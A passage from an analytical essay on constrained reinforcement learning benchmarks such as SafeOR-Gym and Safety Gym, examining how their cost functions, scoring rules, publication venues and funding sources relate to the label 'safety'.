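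| SafeOR-Gym: grid storage | Batteries, lines or generators outside their limits; power imbalance | Equipment damage; grid stability |
| SafeOR-Gym: compressor maintenance | Late, early or interrupted maintenance; running a compressor under repair; missing or exceeding demand | Equipment damage; business target |
| SafeOR-Gym: air separation | Overfull tanks; missed daily demand | Resource limit; business target |

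Several of these costs are closer to real danger than entering a circle on a floor. Ray and colleagues gave damage to power infrastructure as an example of a safety failure, so the two grid-operation tasks fit their definition well. The blending and inventory tasks are more commercial. The harm from a blend outside its specification depends on the product, which might be a fuel that ruins engines or a paint in slightly the wrong shade.

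The cost formulas don't always reflect physical danger. In the maintenance task, starting a compressor while a technician has a hand inside it is perhaps the most likely way to injure someone in the whole suite, but the cost of running a compressor under repair is only a constant times the gas it would have produced. In the grid-storage task, operators switch off one line on a fixed schedule because of wildfire risk. The agent doesn't control this schedule, so its costs don't include fire, although they do include slightly overcharging a battery.

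Many of the costs also count attempts rather than outcomes. If the agent tries to shut down a generator that has to stay on, the simulator records a violation and keeps the generator running. If the agent orders a batch of 50 when the stock only allows 30, the simulator makes 30 and adds the difference of 20 to the cost. Neither mistake would damage a real plant that had the same correction built in. The cost measures how often the agent's plan needs correcting, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure harm.

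Ramanujam and colleagues mark two earlier collections of planning tasks, OR-Gym and SustainGym, as unsuitable for safe RL because both handle violations by penalizing the reward or ending the episode early. SafeOR-Gym reports violations as a separate cost, using a software wrapper of fewer than 50 lines. By this standard, a planning task becomes a safe RL task once the program outputs its penalties separately. Safe RL algorithms need that separate number, but reporting it doesn't make the underlying problem any more dangerous.

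### Unmet demand on both sides of the line

Ray and colleagues wanted safety requirements kept separate from the task, and SafeOR-Gym separates them in its software. Whether a given failure counts as a safety cost or as part of the task varies between environments, most obviously when customers don't get what they need.

In the grid-expansion task, a shortage of electricity is a safety cost. If a region needs $D$ units of power and has only $P$, the cost is

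$$\lambda_0+\lambda_2\,(D-P)^2,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is a fixed charge for any shortage and $\lambda_2$ makes large shortages disproportionately expensive. The reward covers only the price of building generators and lines. In the unit-commitment task, where the agent decides hour by hour which power stations to run, a shortage lowers the reward by a fixed amount per unit and has no effect on the safety cost. The grid-storage task also counts cutting off customers as an economic loss.

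In the simpler unit-commitment task, an agent could gradually shut down every generator, following all the timing rules, and leave everyone without electricity at a safety cost of zero. A well-trained agent wouldn't do this because its reward would be very low. But the safety cost wouldn't count the harm from the power cut, even though a long one can kill people who depend on medical equipment at home.

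The other environments also differ in whether they count unmet demand as a safety cost. Missed deliveries are a safety cost in the air-separation and maintenance tasks, and the maintenance task also counts producing too much gas as a violation. In the two plant-scheduling tasks, unmet demand instead lowers the reward by one and a half times the product's price. In the inventory task, every late order lowers the reward, and a backlog beyond a set limit also incurs a safety cost.

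Each choice may have good modelling reasons. Expansion planners commonly treat demand as something they must meet, while grid operators put a price on cutting customers off as a last resort. Ramanujam and colleagues seem to have followed the conventions of each problem. But "safety cost" then means whatever the planners of that problem usually write as a constraint, so two agents that leave the same town without power can get different safety scores.

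### Eight algorithms against a solver

SafeOR-Gym has a clear advantage over the robot suites because most of its tasks are deterministic. A conventional optimisation program can therefore calculate the highest reward possible without violating any constraint. Ramanujam and colleagues did this with the commercial solver Gurobi and compared eight safe RL algorithms with its results. They count an algorithm as reaching "reasonable optimality" if its reward is within 35 per cent of the optimum and its total cost is below 25.

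Their main comparison has eight test settings, including the maintenance task with and without random breakdowns. TRPO-Lagrangian, one of Ray and colleagues' 2019 baselines, met the cost limit most often, in five settings, and reached reasonable optimality in three. CPO met the limit in four settings, three other algorithms in three each, and the remaining three in one or two.

No algorithm met the limit in the blending task or in either of the plant-scheduling tasks. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the problems, in which a tiny change can have an abrupt effect. For example, if a process needs a batch of at least 20 units and there is stock for only 19, the simulator makes nothing. Most safe RL algorithms learn by small adjustments, which work badly when the result can change suddenly.

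In the air-separation task, part of a supplementary comparison, the lowest total cost was about 11,700. The algorithms that best prevented overfull tanks had learned to produce less, so they began to miss deliveries late in training. Missed deliveries had partly replaced overfull tanks as violations, and the total cost alone doesn't show this.

The inventory task had the opposite problem. All eight algorithms ended with a cost of zero, so the constraint did not distinguish them and the test effectively measured only how much money they made. Their rewards ranged from −14,387 to 7,599. An old rule of thumb, ordering a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level, beat them all with 10,949, within 3 per cent of the optimum of 11,266. The best learning algorithm was about 33 per cent below the optimum, which still counts as reasonably optimal.

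The limit of 25 is also hard to interpret. In Safety Gym it means 25 steps with a violation. In SafeOR-Gym the total adds up tonnes of gas, units of stock and rule breaches, each multiplied by a penalty factor the designers chose. Interrupting maintenance adds $\rho\,e^{n}$ to the total when $n$ days of work remain. If $\rho$ is 1, that is about 7 with two days left and 55 with four, so a single interruption can be well within the limit or more than double it. A different choice of $\rho$ would change which algorithms count as compliant, even if they behaved the same.

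### Scoring by trade-offs

To decide which algorithm performed best overall, Ramanujam and colleagues first discard any algorithm that another beats on both reward and cost. They then combine the two measures into a weighted score,

$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C,$$

where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$ are the reward and the total cost, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each environment. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much reward matters compared with cost. They try 101 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and the algorithm with the highest score over the widest range is the best performer.

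The maintenance task without random breakdowns shows how this can go wrong. The last three columns come from rescaling the published average rewards and costs across all eight algorithms.

| Algorithm | Reward | Total cost | Score, α = 0.2 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
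| SACLag and SACPID | −274 | 11,461 | −0.59 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

TRPO-Lagrangian is the only one of the eight algorithms that meets the limit of 25. It scores highest for α up to about 0.36, FOCOPS scores highest from there to about 0.6, and SACLag and SACPID score highest from there to 1. Ramanujam and colleagues name SACLag and SACPID as the best performers because they lead over the widest range, although their total cost is more than 450 times the limit. The reward in this task covers only electricity and purchases of gas from outside, so the two algorithms probably saved money by producing little and leaving customers without gas.

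Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and favour algorithms with high rewards. In four of the eight settings, the algorithm named as best exceeded the cost limit.

Ray and colleagues' rule would give a very different result, because it ranks every agent that fails to satisfy the constraints below every agent that satisfies them, whatever their rewards. TRPO-Lagrangian would come first in the maintenance task, regardless of how much electricity any agent saved. The rule follows from their argument that a designer shouldn't have to specify how much reward makes up for a loss of safety. The weight α specifies exactly that, and averaging over 101 values of α doesn't avoid the problem, because nothing suggests that all of them are equally reasonable, including α = 1, where cost doesn't count at all.

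The weighted score is useful when no algorithm meets the limit. In the plant-scheduling tasks, Ray and colleagues' rule would tie all eight algorithms for last place, but a researcher would still want to know which came closest. Trade-offs also make sense for some of the costs, since a manager may well accept a few late orders for a much higher profit. Ramanujam and colleagues also publish the number of settings in which each algorithm met the limit, so readers who care only about compliance can check it. But if late orders can simply be traded for profit, it is strange to call them a safety violation. And if neglecting a compressor is a safety problem, it is strange to choose SACLag as the best performer.

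### The same supply chain without the label

A newer benchmark, *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026), allows an unusually direct comparison with SafeOR-Gym's inventory task. Both build on work that Perez and colleagues published in 2021, and both use the same default network of two raw-material suppliers, three factories, two distributors and one retailer that serves one market, with eleven routes for orders.

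Barati and Hu present their benchmark as one for inventory management and don't use the safe RL label in their title, abstract or model description. They mention "safety-stock placement", but safety stock is an old trade term for spare goods kept in case demand is higher than expected. Their model has no separate cost with a threshold. The simulator cuts any order down to what the supplier can deliver, so the agent can't exceed the capacity limits, and a shortage reduces profit by a set amount per missing unit. They list the share of demand met among the business indicators.

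Barati and Hu also model how shortages reduce later demand. This is part of why a backlog matters to a firm, and a limit on the backlog's size leaves it out. In some scenarios, every period with a shortage reduces customers' goodwill by 10 per cent, and every period without one restores it by 1 per cent. Lower goodwill means lower demand. After one shortage, a firm needs 11 periods without another to recover the lost goodwill, and Barati and Hu calculate that goodwill declines in the long run unless at least 91 per cent of periods are free of shortages.

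The practical findings are similar whether or not the problem is called safe RL. In Barati and Hu's main comparison, a conventional planning method with access to demand forecasts earned about 95 per cent of what a planner with perfect foresight would, and the strongest fast learning algorithm earned about 75 per cent. In SafeOR-Gym, too, a conventional method beat every learning algorithm on this network. A company choosing warehouse software would lose little if the problem had never been called safe RL, especially since all eight safe RL algorithms had a safety cost of zero.

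### What a high score proves

An algorithm that does well in these suites can keep its total safety cost below a threshold while earning a good reward in their simulations. Because the cost functions don't separate harm from inconvenience, the scores don't either. Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to a time step spent pressing a wrong button and the same cost to a time step spent in contact with a moving object. In SafeOR-Gym's main unit-commitment task, the algorithm P3O had a perfect safety cost of zero, but its operating expenses were 2.8 times the optimum. Those expenses include penalties for any customers it left without power.

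Researchers who design algorithms can reasonably reply that a benchmark needs abstraction, because an algorithm only receives numbers. To test whether a new way of updating the multiplier keeps the cost under the threshold, they only need a cost that is hard to control. Ray and colleagues chose their objects partly because they pose different challenges: a hazard doesn't block the robot's way, a vase moves when the robot hits it, and a gremlin can run into the robot. Simulated injuries would add nothing to such a test, and abstract tasks are easy to repeat.

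The results give this reply some support. TRPO-Lagrangian controlled costs well in Safety Gym, where tasks involve objects such as vases and gremlins, and did so most often in SafeOR-Gym, where tasks involve compressors and power stations. Some of what makes an algorithm good at meeting constraints apparently carries over. But CPO, which failed to fully satisfy the constraint on almost all Safety Gym tasks, came second in SafeOR-Gym for meeting the cost limit. An algorithm's ranking in one suite therefore doesn't reliably predict its ranking in another, even when both are entirely simulated.

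The reply supports the claim that the suites test constraint satisfaction, which "constrained RL benchmark" would describe exactly, but their names suggest more. To support a claim about safety, the tasks would need to include the features that distinguish serious harm from exceeding a budget, and these can be abstract too. GUARD's target of zero is one such feature, and the random breakdowns in SafeOR-Gym's second maintenance task are another. Irreversibility is a third, but it is mostly missing. In both Safety Gym and SafeOR-Gym, the episode runs to its full length no matter how many violations occur, so an agent can recover from any mistake and go on earning reward. Designers could change this by ending the episode at the first serious violation, as García and Fernández did.

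## Whether venues and funders favour the safety label

If authors can call the same limit either a budget or a safety constraint, they may choose whichever name benefits them more. At least one major conference classifies constrained RL under safety. The evidence that the label helps papers get accepted, or changes what people choose to study, is much weaker.

### Where conferences file the work

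IJCAI indexes the 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues under Markov decision processes, reinforcement learning, and "Safety and robustness", which is part of a larger category called "AI Ethics, Trust, Fairness". The safety heading is reasonable for a survey that mentions healthcare and toxic text.

NeurIPS lists "Safe Reinforcement Learning" among the keywords of *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, a 2022 theory paper whose title doesn't mention safety. Its abstract calls the CMDP an important framework for safe RL, then discusses how much data an algorithm needs. The keyword therefore describes the paper's research area rather than a danger it addresses.

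Other records carry no such label. ICLR's page for CAL, the bidding algorithm by Wu and colleagues, shows neither a subject area nor keywords. Romano's *Safe Online Bid Optimization with Uncertain Return-On-Investment and Budget Constraints* appeared at a 2021 NeurIPS workshop called "Machine Learning Meets Econometrics". That choice of workshop suggests that the word "safe" was probably not meant to pass off advertising research as AI safety.

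These records show that the label exists at IJCAI and among NeurIPS keywords. They are too few to show how often conferences apply it to commercial limits, and they give no information about the categories at ICML or AAAI.

### Whether the word helps a paper get in

Wachi and colleagues' survey cites 44 papers from five large AI conferences. As a rough comparison, the table sorts them by the words in their titles.

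| Conference | "Safe" or "safety" | Only "constrained" or "constraint" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| ICLR | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| ICML | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| IJCAI | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| NeurIPS | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 12 | 3 |

A paper doesn't need the word "safe" to get into these conferences. All five conferences accepted papers that mention only constraints, and in the ICLR row these outnumber the "safe" ones. Wachi and colleagues were looking for work on safe RL, so the larger total for "safe" isn't a sign of favour.

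A reference list also leaves out rejected papers. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers with "safe" in the title and 40 with "constrained", and accepts 30 of the first group and 12 of the second. Far more "safe" papers appear in the proceedings, even though the conference accepted 30 per cent of each group.

Papers about commercial limits have also been accepted at conferences both with and without the safety label. The two Meituan bidding papers, which use the word "safe", appeared at ICML in 2023 and ICLR in 2024. The paper on Alibaba's coupon method, BCORLE(λ), which treats budget limits as separate from safe RL, appeared at NeurIPS in 2021. Alibaba's earlier paper on "budget constrained bidding" appeared in 2018 at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management.

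This comparison can't show that the label caused anything, because the papers also differ in year, methods and strength of results. The Meituan papers also cover much more than advertising. Wu and colleagues test CAL on Safety Gym and on simulated runners with a speed limit before the bidding trial, so reviewers may have accepted the paper mainly for its results on robots.

Peer reviews could be more informative, because a reviewer can object to the word "safe". NeurIPS published a summary of the reviews of *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The reviewers found the problem interesting but were concerned about overlap with earlier work, and some raised their scores after the rebuttal. Judging by the summary, the decision depended largely on novelty. It doesn't specify whether the reviewers were interested in the problem because of safety or because of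 the mathematics.

The reviews of CAL and SafeOR-Gym would be a better test, since both papers apply the word "safety" to business targets. SafeOR-Gym's revisions offer a small, indirect clue. An early version by Ramanujam and colleagues tested five algorithms on problems without randomness. The revised version tests eight, adds random machine failures and describes how to connect the tasks to other software, but its explanation of why compressor maintenance involves safety is almost word for word the same.

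That passage shows no sign that a reviewer questioned the label. This is weak evidence, because authors also revise papers on their own initiative, and a compressor breakdown is one of the easier things in the suite to call a safety problem. A reviewer would have had more reason to object to the limit on late orders.

A good study of acceptance would need rejected papers as well as accepted ones. ICLR makes many of its rejected submissions public, so a study could compare acceptance rates for constrained RL papers with and without "safe" in the title. The comparison would still mix the effect of the word with differences in quality and subject. Sending reviewers the same manuscript under two titles would isolate the effect of the word.

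### Who pays for the work

The safety label might also help attract funding, and funding notes at least show who paid. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the same four sources as Wu and colleagues: China's national science foundation, a research fund of Guangdong province, research funds for Sun Yat-sen University, and Meituan. The same eight people wrote both papers, and five of them did the work at Meituan.

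Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge ExxonMobil, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Office of Naval Research. The NSF award numbers begin with CBET, the code for a division that covers fields including chemical and environmental engineering, or DMS, the code for the mathematics division.

None of the three notes mentions a programme for safety research. Meituan sells advertising and ExxonMobil runs chemical plants, so both had obvious reasons to be interested in the work whatever it was called. Meituan, for example, would presumably have wanted a better bidding program even if the papers had called it "budget-constrained".

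However, a funding note doesn't include the grant application or the funder's reasons for approving it, so one of the public grants could have had safety among its aims. Showing that the label changes what people work on would require finding researchers who changed subject when money for safety became available, or a call for safety research that accepted a spending limit as a safety problem. The funding notes provide no evidence of either.

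The label may have influenced how the Meituan researchers tested their algorithms more than what they chose to study. In the CAL trial, the published methods used for comparison are general safe RL methods, and none was designed for bidding. Lin and colleagues also compared their algorithm with methods for constrained learning, though one was built for coupons. Researchers presenting their work as advertising research would probably have had to beat specialised bidding methods as well. A company choosing a bidding program would find that comparison more useful than one with algorithms developed on simulated robots.

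### What a count of safety papers would include

Funders and policymakers may look at the number of AI safety papers to judge whether the field is growing. Organisations that produce such counts, such as the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, have to decide which papers qualify. Constrained RL is a hard case, and the answer depends on the rule:

- A search for "safe" in titles would find both Meituan papers and SafeOR-Gym, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. It would miss the NeurIPS theory paper.
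- A search of the conferences' own keywords would find the theory paper but not CAL, because its ICLR page has no keywords.
- A search for papers that cite well-known work on AI safety would find CAL, because Wu and colleagues cite the 2016 list of AI safety problems when they write that trial and error can be dangerous.
- A person who read each paper and asked who could get hurt might exclude the bidding trials but keep the tasks about power grids.

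A rise in the number of safety papers, when counted by title, could also partly reflect a change in vocabulary rather than new research. In Wachi and colleagues' list, 29 of the conference papers have "safe" or "safety" in the title and another 12 mention only constraints. If those 12 titles had contained "safe" instead, the count would have risen from 29 to 41, or by about 41 per cent.

### Safetywashing

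Ren and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. They found that language models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose with a measure of the models' general capabilities. A developer could therefore report a safer model after only making it more capable.

Their evidence concerns language models, so it doesn't show that constrained RL has the same problem. But a similar check is possible for the two Meituan trials. In Lin and colleagues' trial, ranking the five algorithms by payments collected gives a similar order to ranking them by how few targets they missed. The rank correlation is 0.7, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. In the last two weeks of the CAL trial, the correlation for the five algorithms listed earlier is also 0.7.

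With only five algorithms, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in nine, so neither trial is strong evidence alone. But both suggest that some of the improvement in "safety" was a general improvement in bidding. Citing the lower violation rates as progress towards preventing physical harm would therefore be safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues' criticism applies less to constrained RL in robot benchmarks, where reward and cost usually conflict. But correlations between scores cannot show whether a cost has anything to do with safety.

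### Why authors might say "safe" anyway

Authors can use the word "safety" without seeking any advantage with venues or funders. Lin and colleagues describe safe RL as learning a policy that maximises long-term reward "while satisfying certain constraints". By that definition, training a bidding program with a return target counts as safe RL.

Authors also have to compare their work with the closest existing methods. Under the heading "Safe Offline RL", Lin and colleagues discuss five methods that learn from old data under constraints. Only two of the original papers have "safe" in their titles, so the heading extended the safety label to the other three. Two of those have "constrained" or "constraints" in their titles, and the third is the coupon paper.

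Software can have the same effect. Ramanujam and colleagues built SafeOR-Gym to work with OmniSafe, a library of safe RL algorithms, and say it needs only minimal changes to work with other such libraries. The word "safe" in the name indicates compatibility to someone who wants to run these algorithms.

In auction research, Golrezaei and Sahoo's *Learning Safe Strategies for Value Maximizing Buyers in Uniform Price Auctions* calls a bidding strategy safe if it is guaranteed to meet the buyer's return target in every auction, whatever others bid. Every winner in these auctions pays the same price per unit, which is never more than the winner's own bid. Suppose a buyer values one unit at 10 and a second at 6, and wants to pay no more than the goods are worth. Bidding 8 each for two units is safe because the buyer will pay at most 16 for goods worth 16, but bidding 9 each is unsafe because the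 buyer might pay 18.

The longer 2022 version of Romano's paper also gives "safe" a technical meaning. One of its algorithms learns to bid almost as well as possible but can break the constraints in a steady share of rounds. The variant with "safe" in its name keeps the total number of violations below a fixed limit, with high probability, but continues to lose some value round after round.

These explanations account well for the word in a title or heading, but less well for some of the introductions, which warn of catastrophes although neither a compatible library nor a close rival method required it. Ramanujam and colleagues list resource capacities with speed limits and stability margins, as constraints whose violation can lead to "irreversible damage or hazards". Lin and colleagues also warn of catastrophic violations.

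The researchers probably wanted to make their work sound important, as most people do when they write an introduction. They may have had in mind reviewers, funders, or engineers who distrust programs that learn by trial and error. The label may have had no effect on reviewers, even if the researchers hoped to impress them.
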